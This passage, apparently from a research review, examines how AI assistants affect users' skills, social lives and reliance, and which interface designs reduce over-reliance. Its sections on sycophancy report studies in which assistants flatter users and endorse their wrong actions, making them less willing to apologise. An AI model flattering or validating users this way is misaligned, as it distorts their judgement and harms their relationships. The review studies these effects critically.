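One experiment with logic puzzles fits the practice explanation better than the others. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 people put six objects in order by following a set of rules, first alone, then for 20 minutes with or without help, then alone again. Each request for help revealed the position of one object and deducted part of a point, and one group lost more per request than another. Unlike Liu's participants, these participants earned money for every puzzle they solved in the final test.

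In that test, the groups placed equally many objects correctly, but the group that had previously had cheap help averaged 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group that had had no help. People in the slower group seem to have kept trying, and their pace is what one would expect from people with less practice. All the groups had improved since the start. However, the experiment was a weak test of heavy reliance because 33 of the 82 people who could ask for help never did.

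Researchers could test more directly whether people give up sooner because they expect fast answers, have lost practice, or are annoyed at losing the assistant. An assistant that waited a minute before giving the full answer would save people as much work as a fast one, without teaching them to expect speed. If the fast assistant's users then gave up sooner on their own than the slow one's, lost practice couldn't explain the difference. A test on an unrelated task would also help, since missing practice at fractions shouldn't make anyone worse at anagrams. Telling people exactly when they would lose the assistant should reduce the annoyance.

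A trial listed in the AEA RCT Registry addresses the question more directly. Participants work with or without a chatbot, then choose between a shorter, easier task and a longer, harder one, and the researchers measure how much payment they want for taking the harder one. This would show whether people become less willing to take on hard work after using a chatbot, but not whether an expectation of quick answers is the cause.

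### Practice at school and at work

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran a trial with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, the students practised it, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades, so the students had more reason to try than people whose pay doesn't depend on their answers.

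The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three ways of practising. The first group had only their notes and textbook. The second also had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT that ran on GPT-4. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had the teachers' solutions, a list of common mistakes, and instructions to give hints instead of full answers.

During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, students who had practised with GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. The group without AI averaged 32 out of 100, so the loss was about five marks. Students who had practised with GPT Tutor did about as well as the group without AI, so the hints prevented the harm but produced no measurable extra learning.

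The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* concludes that students mostly copied GPT Base's answers without taking in the reasoning, right or wrong. The researchers tested whether bad answers had caused the loss, because GPT Base was right only 51% of the time when they asked it for the solution. They matched each exam problem to a similar practice problem and found that faulty reasoning from GPT Base lowered students' marks on the practice problem but had no clear effect on the matching exam problem.

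The students with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam, so self-assessment is a poor substitute for a withdrawal test. The trial ran over a school term, but each exam came straight after practice on the same topic, so it amounts to four short withdrawal tests rather than one long one.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar effect among people who could already program. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library new to all of them. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. According to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people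 spent up to 11 minutes interacting with the assistant.

The largest gap was in debugging, the skill needed to catch an agent's silent mistakes. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned. Within the AI group, the twelve people who relied on the assistant to write or fix their code averaged below 40%, while the twelve who asked about concepts or sought explanations averaged 65% or more. All 24 chose their own approach, as Liu's hint-seekers did, and Shen and Tamkin sorted them into six patterns of use, with two to seven people in each.

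### What have years of access done?

Short experiments can't show what happens to students who have had chatbots for years. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) looked for long-term effects in ten years of records from ALEKS, an online maths platform. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that involve reading and manipulating a graph on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on word problems fell by 27% in college, 31% in high school and 9% in middle school, relative to the time they spent on graph problems. There was no measurable change among ten- and eleven-year-olds.

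The researchers then examined a college placement test from the same company. Students again sped up on word problems, but only when nobody supervised the test. They also seemed to know less. On randomly assigned questions in supervised tests, the odds of getting a word problem right fell by 25% relative to graph problems (95% confidence interval 2% to 44%), which would lower a 60% chance of a correct answer to about 53%. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%.

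The fall in one setting and the rise in the other may have different causes, although Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI is likely to explain both. Students who use AI during unsupervised tests would produce the rise, whatever caused the fall. A decline in reading skills, for example, could make word problems harder without affecting graph problems as much.

The researchers couldn't see who used AI. They also took study times and test results from different groups of students, so they couldn't tell whether the students who rushed were the ones who knew less. Each year's students were different people, so the results don't measure a decline in any individual. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. The results are still a good reason to suspect that chatbots have reduced what students learn from homework.

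### When users learn as much or more

People who learn with AI can also know more after it is taken away. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen group could use any AI tool. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, that group scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later it was still 5.1 points ahead. The AI group broke the rules of the first test more often, but Contractor and Reyes estimate that this explains at most a modest share of the gain.

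These results may differ from those of the fraction experiments because the assistant replaced different work. Liu's participants who asked for answers had the assistant do the arithmetic, and were then tested on arithmetic. Contractor and Reyes tested students on facts and concepts, but AI most obviously saved them work on drafting. Students with access to AI spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching. Those who mainly had the AI write for them produced better essays at the time, but that advantage disappeared when they wrote alone a week later.

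Users may also adjust over a longer period. Park, Orozco Vasquez and Conati, in *Characterizing Students' LLM Usage Behaviors and Their Association with Learning*, followed 68 students through a university course on reading and criticising research papers. The students could use language models for their weekly assignments if they reported it, and 23 did so at least once. In three midterm exams, they did the same kind of work without AI.

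| Midterm | Average, no AI use so far | Average, some AI use | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 79.6 | 71.2 | 8.4 |
| Second | 74.7 | 70.6 | 4.1 |
| Third | 82.2 | 80.5 | 1.8 |

Park and colleagues see this as encouraging evidence that most students learned to use AI in ways that didn't hold them back. That may be right, but the gap first narrowed because the non-users' average fell, not because the users caught up. With so few students, the true gap at the third exam could still be about seven points or slightly favour the users. The students also chose whether to use AI, so the early gap may have existed before they started using it.

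Users also differed from one another in ways the average doesn't show. Sixteen used AI in a third of their assignments or less, mostly early in the term. The seven who used it in at least half of their assignments were 7–8% behind the lighter users on all three exams. One student who came to rely on AI summaries of the papers scored 65%, then 48%, then 38%. Another, who used AI heavily but never to write whole answers, improved from 69% to 79%.

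Unlike most users of assistants, these students regularly got evidence of what they could do alone. Each midterm in effect tested them without the assistant, and a bad result gave them a reason to change. The paralegal never has to summarise a contract without help, so she gets no such warning. But even a warning may not be enough. INSEAD Knowledge describes a chess-training study in which students who could get AI help on demand knew they were relying on it too much but used it more and more anyway.

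### From minutes to years

Liu and colleagues warn that if their findings hold over longer periods, the effects of daily use could be profound and hard to reverse. But they say they don't know whether the effects build up or fade with continued use, or even whether they last a few hours.

The loss must level off with repeated use, or people must recover from it. If each session with an assistant lowered scores by six points, as in the second experiment, and people never recovered, nobody would be able to do fractions after thirteen sessions. An experiment that ends after 15 minutes can't show which happens, but it can show that someone who has just copied answers is less ready for the next problem than someone who has just practised. That matters to a student with an exam that afternoon, but it may not matter to an accountant who learned fractions thirty years ago.

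People with established skills may lose them through disuse, as some researchers suspect happens to drivers who rely on GPS. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a study of doctors who search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI afterwards. The fall is serious if AI caused it, but other things may have changed over the same period. The paper also cites an experiment by Karny and colleagues in which people did better with AI and showed no loss of skill afterwards.

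*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that controlled studies can measure whether people gain skills, but only on a small scale, while usage records cover huge numbers of people but don't show what they have learned. A randomised trial lasting months would help, but it might be hard to keep the comparison group from using AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, which lasted a single session, 35% of the people who weren't supposed to use AI did so anyway.

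## Does an agreeable assistant change what users expect of other people?

An assistant may also affect how its users see other people. Suppose the paralegal drafts a difficult letter to a client. Her supervisor is busy until three, then reads it in a hurry and crosses out half. She would have been glad of the help a year ago, but she has since become used to an assistant that replies at once, praises her drafts and answers as many questions as she asks. The same supervisor may now seem slow and harsh to her.

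Some users say they compare people with AI. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), an interview study of people with close relationships with chatbots, argues that AI creates a standard no human partner can keep meeting. One interviewee said AI "outperforms real friends" because they didn't have to consider its preferences. But another got on better with their partner after AI had relieved some of their stress. To find out whether agreeable assistants cause such changes, researchers have to vary how agreeable the assistant is.

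### Five studies of an agreeable assistant

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) report five preregistered studies with 3,075 people in the United States. They compared versions of an assistant, all built from GPT-4o. They told the sycophantic version to agree with users' views and support them. The neutral version presented several perspectives without taking sides, and a second step removed any leftover praise or agreement. The last two studies added a challenging version, which questioned users' views and offered counterarguments.

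In the first study, 228 people described a personal situation and rated how much different kinds of support would matter to them, either from an AI or from someone close. They wanted understanding and recognition much more from people than from AI, but valued practical advice about equally from both. In the second, 391 people discussed their situation with the sycophantic or the neutral version. The sycophantic version made them feel more understood and validated, which is what people say they mainly want from friends and family, but they rated its practical advice no higher than the neutral version's.

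In the third study, 592 people named someone they would normally ask for advice, discussed their situation with an assistant, and then predicted how a conversation with that person would go. Those who used the sycophantic version expected to need more effort to make that person understand them, and felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough. The first result is the most direct evidence that an agreeable assistant raises users' standards for other people, but it is only a prediction, which people made minutes after the chat.

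The fourth study lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants. Some had no assistant, and the rest had twelve conversations about personal matters, such as relationships and careers, with one of the three versions. The assistant kept no memory of earlier conversations.

The table compares users of the sycophantic version with users of the neutral one. The effect size, *d*, is the difference between the two groups divided by the typical spread between people. The last column shows the estimated number of random pairs out of 100, each with one user from each group, in which the user of the sycophantic version would score higher. With no effect, the number would be 50. The estimates assume that scores follow a bell curve.

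| Outcome | Effect size (*d*) | Sycophantic version higher, out of 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| *After one conversation* | | |
| Felt validated by the assistant | 0.73 | 70 |
| Felt emotionally supported by it | 0.54 | 65 |
| Felt they had talked about it enough | 0.26 | 57 |
| Expected effort to be understood by a confidant | 0.18 | 55 |
| *Over three weeks* | | |
| Preference for AI over close people for advice | 0.19 | 55 |
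| Satisfaction with social interactions | −0.20 | 44 |
| Time spent with other people | −0.03 (not significant) | 49 |
| Felt understood by other people | −0.08 (not significant) | 48 |

Sycophancy affected how people felt about the assistant much more than it affected their relationships. Average satisfaction with social interactions was 5.51 out of 7 with the sycophantic version and 5.70 with the neutral one, a difference equivalent to about one person in five giving a rating one point lower. People in the sycophantic group still preferred to ask friends and family for advice rather than the AI, but their preference was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group. As in the five-day trial of personalised models, a smaller preference doesn't by itself show that people became less willing to ask their friends.

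### Did the agreeable assistant raise the standard?

The researchers assigned the versions at random, so they can attribute these differences to how the assistant responded. But the satisfaction result compares only the two assistants, because the group without AI filled in just the first and last surveys and has no matching weekly ratings. The sycophantic version may have made people less satisfied with their social lives, or the neutral version may have helped people get on better with others by offering other perspectives.

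It also isn't clear that repeated use mattered much. The difference in whom people would ask for advice appeared early and then persisted, but it should have grown if people were gradually coming to expect more of others. People did feel more understood by the assistant as the weeks went on, especially if it was sycophantic.

The researchers also chose topics in which the user had done or was considering something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Someone who mostly asks an assistant about spreadsheets would encounter much less of this kind of agreement.

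Ibrahim and colleagues argue that being effortlessly understood by an assistant leads people to expect more of human relationships. As evidence, they report that satisfaction depended on the gap between how understood people felt by others and by the AI. This gap averaged 0.56 points with the neutral AI and 0.13 with the sycophantic AI, and it statistically accounted for 41% of the effect on satisfaction.

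This is weaker evidence than it seems, because people with unsupportive friends will tend to have both a small gap and low satisfaction, whatever the assistant does. Feeling understood by the AI did not account for the link on its own, which suggests that much of it came from how people felt about their friends. If people's standards had risen, they might also have felt less understood by others, but there was no significant difference in how understood they felt.

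People's actual conversations with each other may have got worse instead. The sycophantic version gave advice that was more self-focused and less considerate of others, and people were more willing to act on it. The paralegal might be less satisfied with her supervisor because she now expects more praise, or because she followed advice to send him an angry email.

### Why did most people choose agreement?

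In the fifth study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three versions, without knowing which was which, and chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version, compared with the third expected by chance. They were especially likely to say that it had understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice, and people who chose the challenging version more often called its advice the most objective.

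People's early impressions of an assistant may change after three weeks of use, but they influence which assistant people keep using and which answers they rate highly.

A brief conversation can change whom people want to talk to next. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people spent five minutes discussing an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. Those who talked to an AI were then more likely to choose an AI over a stranger for their next such conversation. But people who talked to a stranger found that person much less judgemental than they had expected.

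Someone who confides only in an assistant because they fear that other people will judge them never gets the evidence that would correct the fear. Their expectations of other people could stay too low even if the assistant did nothing to lower them.

### Advice about quarrels

An assistant can also affect a relationship by giving advice about it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested eleven leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases where members of a Reddit forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

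The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, people imagined being in the wrong in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a critical assistant.

People who got sycophantic replies were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or try to repair the relationship. Their willingness was 28% and 21% lower in the imagined disputes and 10% lower in the real ones, where the difference was about half a point on a seven-point scale. In an exploratory analysis of the messages people wrote to the other person, 50% of those who got sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

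People rated a reply lower when told it came from an AI rather than a person, but the reply influenced them just as much. They also trusted the sycophantic assistant more and were more willing to return to it. Users who doubt an assistant's advice, or know that the assistant tends to agree with them, may therefore still become more certain that they are right.

These experiments had no neutral comparison, because people often took neutral replies as approval. If people's willingness to apologise would have been 4.5 out of 7 without any advice, a half-point difference could mean that agreement lowered it to 4.0, that criticism raised it to 5.0, or that each had a smaller effect. Ibrahim and colleagues compared sycophantic with neutral advice in an additional study of 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, sycophantic advice had not made people blame the other person more or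 consider that person's perspective less. The studies measured different things, so they don't contradict each other, but criticism may explain part of the difference Cheng and colleagues found.

For some users, a critical adviser is still the right comparison. If the paralegal would otherwise have asked a friend who would have told her to apologise, she loses that criticism by asking an agreeable assistant. But the experiments can't show whether repeated advice from an agreeable assistant damages relationships, because each person got advice only once and the researchers measured what people intended or wrote, not whether they reconciled with anyone.

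### Two weeks without AI

Most people use assistants mainly for practical tasks, but even this use may affect their social lives. To test this, Zhao, Wang and colleagues recruited 625 people in the United States who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, 2026). Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of them, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

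The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI assistants for fourteen days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group. By the same calculation as in the table, if one person were picked at random from each group, the person from the fourteen-day group would be less lonely in about 53 pairs out of 100, compared with 50 if the groups did not differ. The fourteen-day group also had more frequent in-person contact, by 0.18 standard deviations, and reported slightly more social support. The average difference in time spent socialising was not statistically significant, although it grew over the two weeks. There was no significant effect on mood, general well-being or hours worked.

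Two weeks after the break, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. The fourteen-day group said they were using AI less than the others, but there was no significant difference in the ChatGPT records that some participants shared. If the lasting effect is real, it may have come from contacts that people made or renewed during the break.

The random assignment is a good reason to think the break caused the changes, but there are several reasons for caution:

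- **The effect is small.** Dolan (2026), in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*, points out that the researchers had planned a study large enough to detect an effect of 0.30, three times what they found. Such a study can easily overestimate a small effect. The main analysis also differed from the preregistered one, although the original method gave similar estimates.
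- **More people left the one-day group.** About 26% of it dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the fourteen-day group. If the people who left were less lonely than those who stayed, the one-day group would look lonelier than it really was. The researchers adjusted for dropout, but no adjustment can fully account for differences they didn't measure.
- **Everyone knew how long their break was.** People may have expected two weeks without AI to do them good and answered accordingly. But those expectations should also have improved their ratings of mood and well-being, which didn't change significantly.

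### Asking a person instead

Giving up a tool for practical work could make people less lonely because it gives them more reasons to talk to each other, even when they aren't looking for company. Suppose the paralegal can't remember how her firm words a particular clause. Without the assistant, which would answer in seconds, she asks a colleague, who finds an example and mentions that his daughter has just started school. The next day he asks for her help with something.

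Participants in Zhao and colleagues' study gave similar examples, such as asking relatives for recipes and brainstorming with coworkers. Even a blunt assistant could displace these conversations, so this explanation doesn't depend on people expecting more of each other.

Turning to other people instead of an AI probably doesn't fully explain the fall in loneliness. When people in the fourteen-day group described how their social lives had changed, only 7.7% of responses explicitly mentioned asking other people for something they would have asked an AI. If those people alone had produced the average effect, their loneliness would have had to fall by about 1.3 standard deviations, an implausibly large drop. Others may have asked people for help without mentioning it. Some said they had sought more interaction in general (18.8%), or had more free time or fewer distractions (9.2%). Another 42.3%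 of responses reported little or no change.

The researchers also found that people who socialised more or were more satisfied with their social lives after one week tended to be less lonely at the end. But they randomised the break from AI, not the socialising, and less lonely people may be more inclined to go out.

A separate trial supports the idea that ordinary contact with people matters. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes how 296 new university students spent a few minutes each day for two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI or writing one sentence in a journal. Only the students who texted another student became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot was no better than the journal at reducing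 loneliness. It didn't make the students lonelier, but if an assistant replaces conversations with people, its pleasant replies may not make up for the loss.

The two longer American experiments are consistent with each other if an assistant's style and its availability have separate effects. Ibrahim and colleagues varied the assistant's style, and people with the agreeable version were less satisfied with their social interactions but spent just as much time with others. When Zhao and colleagues removed assistants altogether, people saw others more often, but their rise in satisfaction fell just short of statistical significance. Making an assistant less flattering might therefore improve users' satisfaction with their social interactions without leading them to see other people more often.

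### Do heavy users become lonelier?

Other trials found no clear effect on people's social lives. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks by text or one of two kinds of voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. None of these conditions had a significant main effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. However, people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, regardless of condition.

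This trial can't show whether chatbots in general make people lonelier, because everyone in it used one. The link between heavy use and loneliness doesn't show this either, because the researchers didn't randomly assign how much each person used the chatbot. Li and colleagues say that when users become more isolated, the assistant may be contributing to the isolation, responding to it, or both.

Suppose 100 people join such a trial, and 20 of them go through a break-up in the second week. Those 20 become lonelier and start chatting for half an hour a day, while the other 80 continue to chat for five minutes a day. By the end, the heavy users are lonelier than the light users, even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start wouldn't fix this, because the break-ups happened later. To measure the effect of heavy use, researchers would have to randomly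 assign people to different amounts of daily use.

The deactivation experiment offers a limited check on whether more daily use causes more loneliness. If it does, the heaviest users should benefit most from a break, but the effect of the break didn't depend on how long people said they used AI each day. It was larger for people with older ChatGPT accounts. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time, though early adopters may also differ from later ones in other ways.

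*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) did have a comparison group without a chatbot. Its 183 participants either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises the result as no overall effect on social health, loneliness or human relationships. This is evidence against a large effect, but the trial could easily have missed effects as small as those Ibrahim and Zhao reported. A simple two-group comparison needs roughly 800 people to reliably detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations.

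## Which interface designs keep users thinking for themselves?

A less flattering assistant might help the paralegal get on with her colleagues, but it wouldn't necessarily get her to open the contracts again. Designers have mostly tried to encourage that kind of checking with interfaces that ask for the user's own answer first, explain the recommendation, state how sure the assistant is, reply with questions, or show a warning. Most experiments on these designs lasted a single session, but users get used to an interface over time, just as they do to an assistant.

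### Answering before the assistant does

Users who commit to an answer before seeing the assistant's can check one against the other with almost no extra effort. If a paralegal reviewing a contract writes down sixty days and the assistant then answers thirty, she knows that at least one answer is wrong. She also gets practice at reading contracts, and accepting the output is no longer a one-click habit.

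In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this design and two others. Researchers call all three "cognitive forcing functions" because they push people to think before acting on a recommendation. In a session of about 15 minutes, 199 online workers looked at pictures of meals and had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them with estimates of the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. For a quarter of the meals, it picked the wrong ingredient to remove.

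With the three forcing designs, people had to either answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. With the simpler designs, they saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, and one version also showed a confidence figure whenever the AI was unsure. The table combines the forcing designs because they didn't differ significantly from one another.

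| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs cut over-reliance by a quarter, but people who used them still did much worse on the cases the AI got wrong than people with no AI. They also did no better overall. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion at once and about 67% with the forcing designs. They seem to have rejected more bad advice but also slightly more good advice. On a stricter measure, which counted people as following the AI only if they also chose its replacement, over-reliance fell from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance.

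People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). The more they liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. A company that chooses its interface by user ratings may therefore choose one that leads people to miss more of the AI's mistakes.

Buçinca and colleagues report that the forcing designs mostly benefited people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called "need for cognition", but this depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs raised the share who picked the right ingredient from 8% to 29% among people high in the trait, and from 9% to 26% among people low in it. The groups differed more in the share who got both choices right, which rose from 2% to 11% among people high in the trait and from 3% to 6% among the rest. People high in the trait also liked and trusted the forcing designs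 less than the simpler ones, while the others rated the two kinds of design about the same.

Answering first can also make people use an assistant more. In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) tested 130 people in a single session on two puzzles with tempting wrong answers. People without AI got 33% right, and people who could consult ChatGPT from the start got 49%. A third group, who could try each puzzle alone first, got 38% right on the first try and 67% after consulting ChatGPT. They also sent it about twice as many prompts as the group that had it from the start. But ChatGPT's answers, which the researchers had prepared, were always correct, so the best strategy was to ask and copy. The experiment shows that a first attempt can make people more willing to take good advice. It doesn't show whether they would have rejected bad advice.

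The main drawback of having users start alone is the time it takes. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to act as city councillors and write an essay on whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water it had contaminated. Participants had seven documents of varying quality and either 10 or 30 minutes. With 10 minutes, people who had a chatbot for the first third of the time scored an average of 3.80 points, against 2.75 for people who had none. With 30 minutes, people who started alone tended to write better essays. Those who got the chatbot only for the last third also wrote less one-sided essays than people who never had it. Starting alone may therefore not help users who are short of time, such as a lawyer with ten minutes before a meeting.

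### When does an explanation help?

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, notes that studies have often linked explanations to over-reliance, even though an explanation should let users judge whether the assistant's reasoning is sound. The rule for when a check is worth making, (1 − *r*) × *d* × *L* > *c*, helps explain why. If users treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, they raise their estimate of reliability, *r*, whether the answer is right or wrong, and they check less. An explanation that makes mistakes easier to find gives them reason to check more, because it reduces the effort a check takes, *c*, or raises the chance that the check succeeds, *d*.

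In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues ran five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. The researchers varied how hard the mazes were, how hard the explanations were to use and how much people could earn, and all three affected over-reliance. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze. People who ignore an explanation may therefore be making a reasonable choice about effort, and designers can change that choice by making answers easier to check.

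A link that opens the contract at the right line might cut the paralegal's check from one minute to ten seconds. A fluent paragraph about why the notice period is thirty days wouldn't make checking faster, because she would still have to find the clause. In the earlier example of letters, she stopped checking when she estimated the assistant's reliability at about 94%. With ten-second checks, she would continue until her estimate reached 99%, which takes 32 successes in a row instead of 15. If the assistant is actually right 90% of the time, the chance that her first 32 letters all look correct is about 7%, compared with about 29% for the first 15.

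A link to one clause doesn't show users a second clause that the assistant overlooked, though. Evidence the assistant selects can also make a wrong answer more convincing, as Chanda's study of physicians suggests.

### Saying how sure the assistant is

When an assistant states how uncertain it is, users can estimate the reliability of each answer, not just of the assistant or the kind of task, so they can save their effort for the doubtful answers.

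The way an assistant words its uncertainty can affect how readily people accept its answers. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant.

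Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, found that people overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with a model's usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The study didn't follow people over repeated use, so we don't know whether they would still notice "I'm not sure" after reading it for a month.

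A confidence figure may have less effect than uncertainty expressed in words. In the meal experiment, adding a figure to the explanation when the AI was unsure made no significant difference. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) suggests using a model's probabilities to decide which recommendations to examine more closely, but warns that a model can be confidently wrong. Explanations or other evidence may help in those cases. Even when the stated uncertainty is accurate, people may reject some correct answers that are marked as uncertain.

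### Questions and hints

An assistant can also give the user questions or hints instead of the answer. The user then gets practice by doing the work, and there is no finished answer to trigger a habit of accepting what the assistant says.

Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, compared an ordinary chatbot with six versions that each added a different kind of friction. In sessions of about an hour, 24 people each wrote eight short texts, one with each of the seven chatbots and one alone. When they later tried to recall what they had written, their average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.38 for the text written with the ordinary chatbot, 0.88 for the one written alone, and about 0.78 for the one written with a chatbot that only asked questions. Having to draft a response before the chatbot replied did not improve recall.

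All six kinds of friction made the work slower and more demanding than the ordinary chatbot did. The question-asking version roughly doubled the average writing time, from 3.2 minutes to 6.1. On average, every version with friction also took longer than writing alone, so someone who only wanted to do their own thinking could have finished sooner without the chatbot. Friction has to offer something that working alone doesn't, such as a question the writer wouldn't have thought of. One participant found the questions useful for deciding what to think about, but another already knew what they wanted to argue and needed supporting information.

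People also found ways around the rules. One version required prompts of at least twenty words, and one participant padded theirs with repeated letters. Another participant pasted the chatbot's earlier replies back into the prompt.

Questions meant to reduce over-reliance can still fail to do so when people answer them properly. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks in a one-hour session. Some had to identify the assumptions behind each plan, some had to answer "what if" questions about changing a step, some did both, and some got no questions. The researchers conclude that the questions about assumptions were the most effective at reducing over-reliance. But people who got them did significantly better only than the "what if" group, which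 accepted the most flawed work. They did not do significantly better than people who got no questions. Users rated the "what if" questions as more helpful.

Ideally, people who use an assistant that asks questions would start asking themselves similar ones. *Stop Writing for Me* (2026) describes a tool that asked people questions about a character they were interpreting, instead of writing for them. When they no longer had the tool, they rated how much they still recalled its style of questioning or came up with similar questions, and averaged 4.87 out of 7. The paper calls this a lasting cognitive habit, but the score is self-reported and less than one point above the middle of the scale.

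In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each introduced a study or learning mode that guides students with questions and hints. The closest earlier trial evidence comes from Bastani's maths tutor, whose hints avoided harm but added no measurable learning. That tutor had the teachers' solutions, which a general study mode usually lacks. The researchers also decided which classes got it, whereas a student who finds a study mode tiresome can switch back to the ordinary assistant and ask for the answer. A voluntary mode may therefore mostly serve students who would have asked for hints anyway.

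### How quickly do people stop noticing warnings?

Many chatbots display a standing reminder that they can make mistakes. This design takes the least effort for everyone, since users can simply ignore it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists disclaimers and extra clicks among the ways to reduce reliance.

A warning can fail even when it is new. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) asked 669 writers to edit an AI-written paragraph and then choose between AI writing and their own. Some first had to acknowledge a pop-up warning, for example that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. Writers who got no warning edited 23.1% of the AI's paragraphs and preferred its writing to their own 57.8% of the time. None of the warnings reliably changed either figure. The writers had hardly had time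 to tire of the pop-up, so they may have understood the warning and not been bothered by it.

Repetition also weakens people's response to a message, an effect called habituation. Most of the evidence comes from computer security. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that activity in the brain's visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling after that. The review *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* describes a study in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures.

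In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues followed users for three weeks and found that they heeded standard warnings much less by the end. When the warnings' appearance kept changing, compliance fell more slowly and remained high. In a passage quoted by Boing Boing's *Eye tracking and fMRI confirm that we don't even perceive security warnings* (2018), the same researchers say that attention partly recovered from one day to the next when people saw no warnings, but not enough to offset the decline over a working week.

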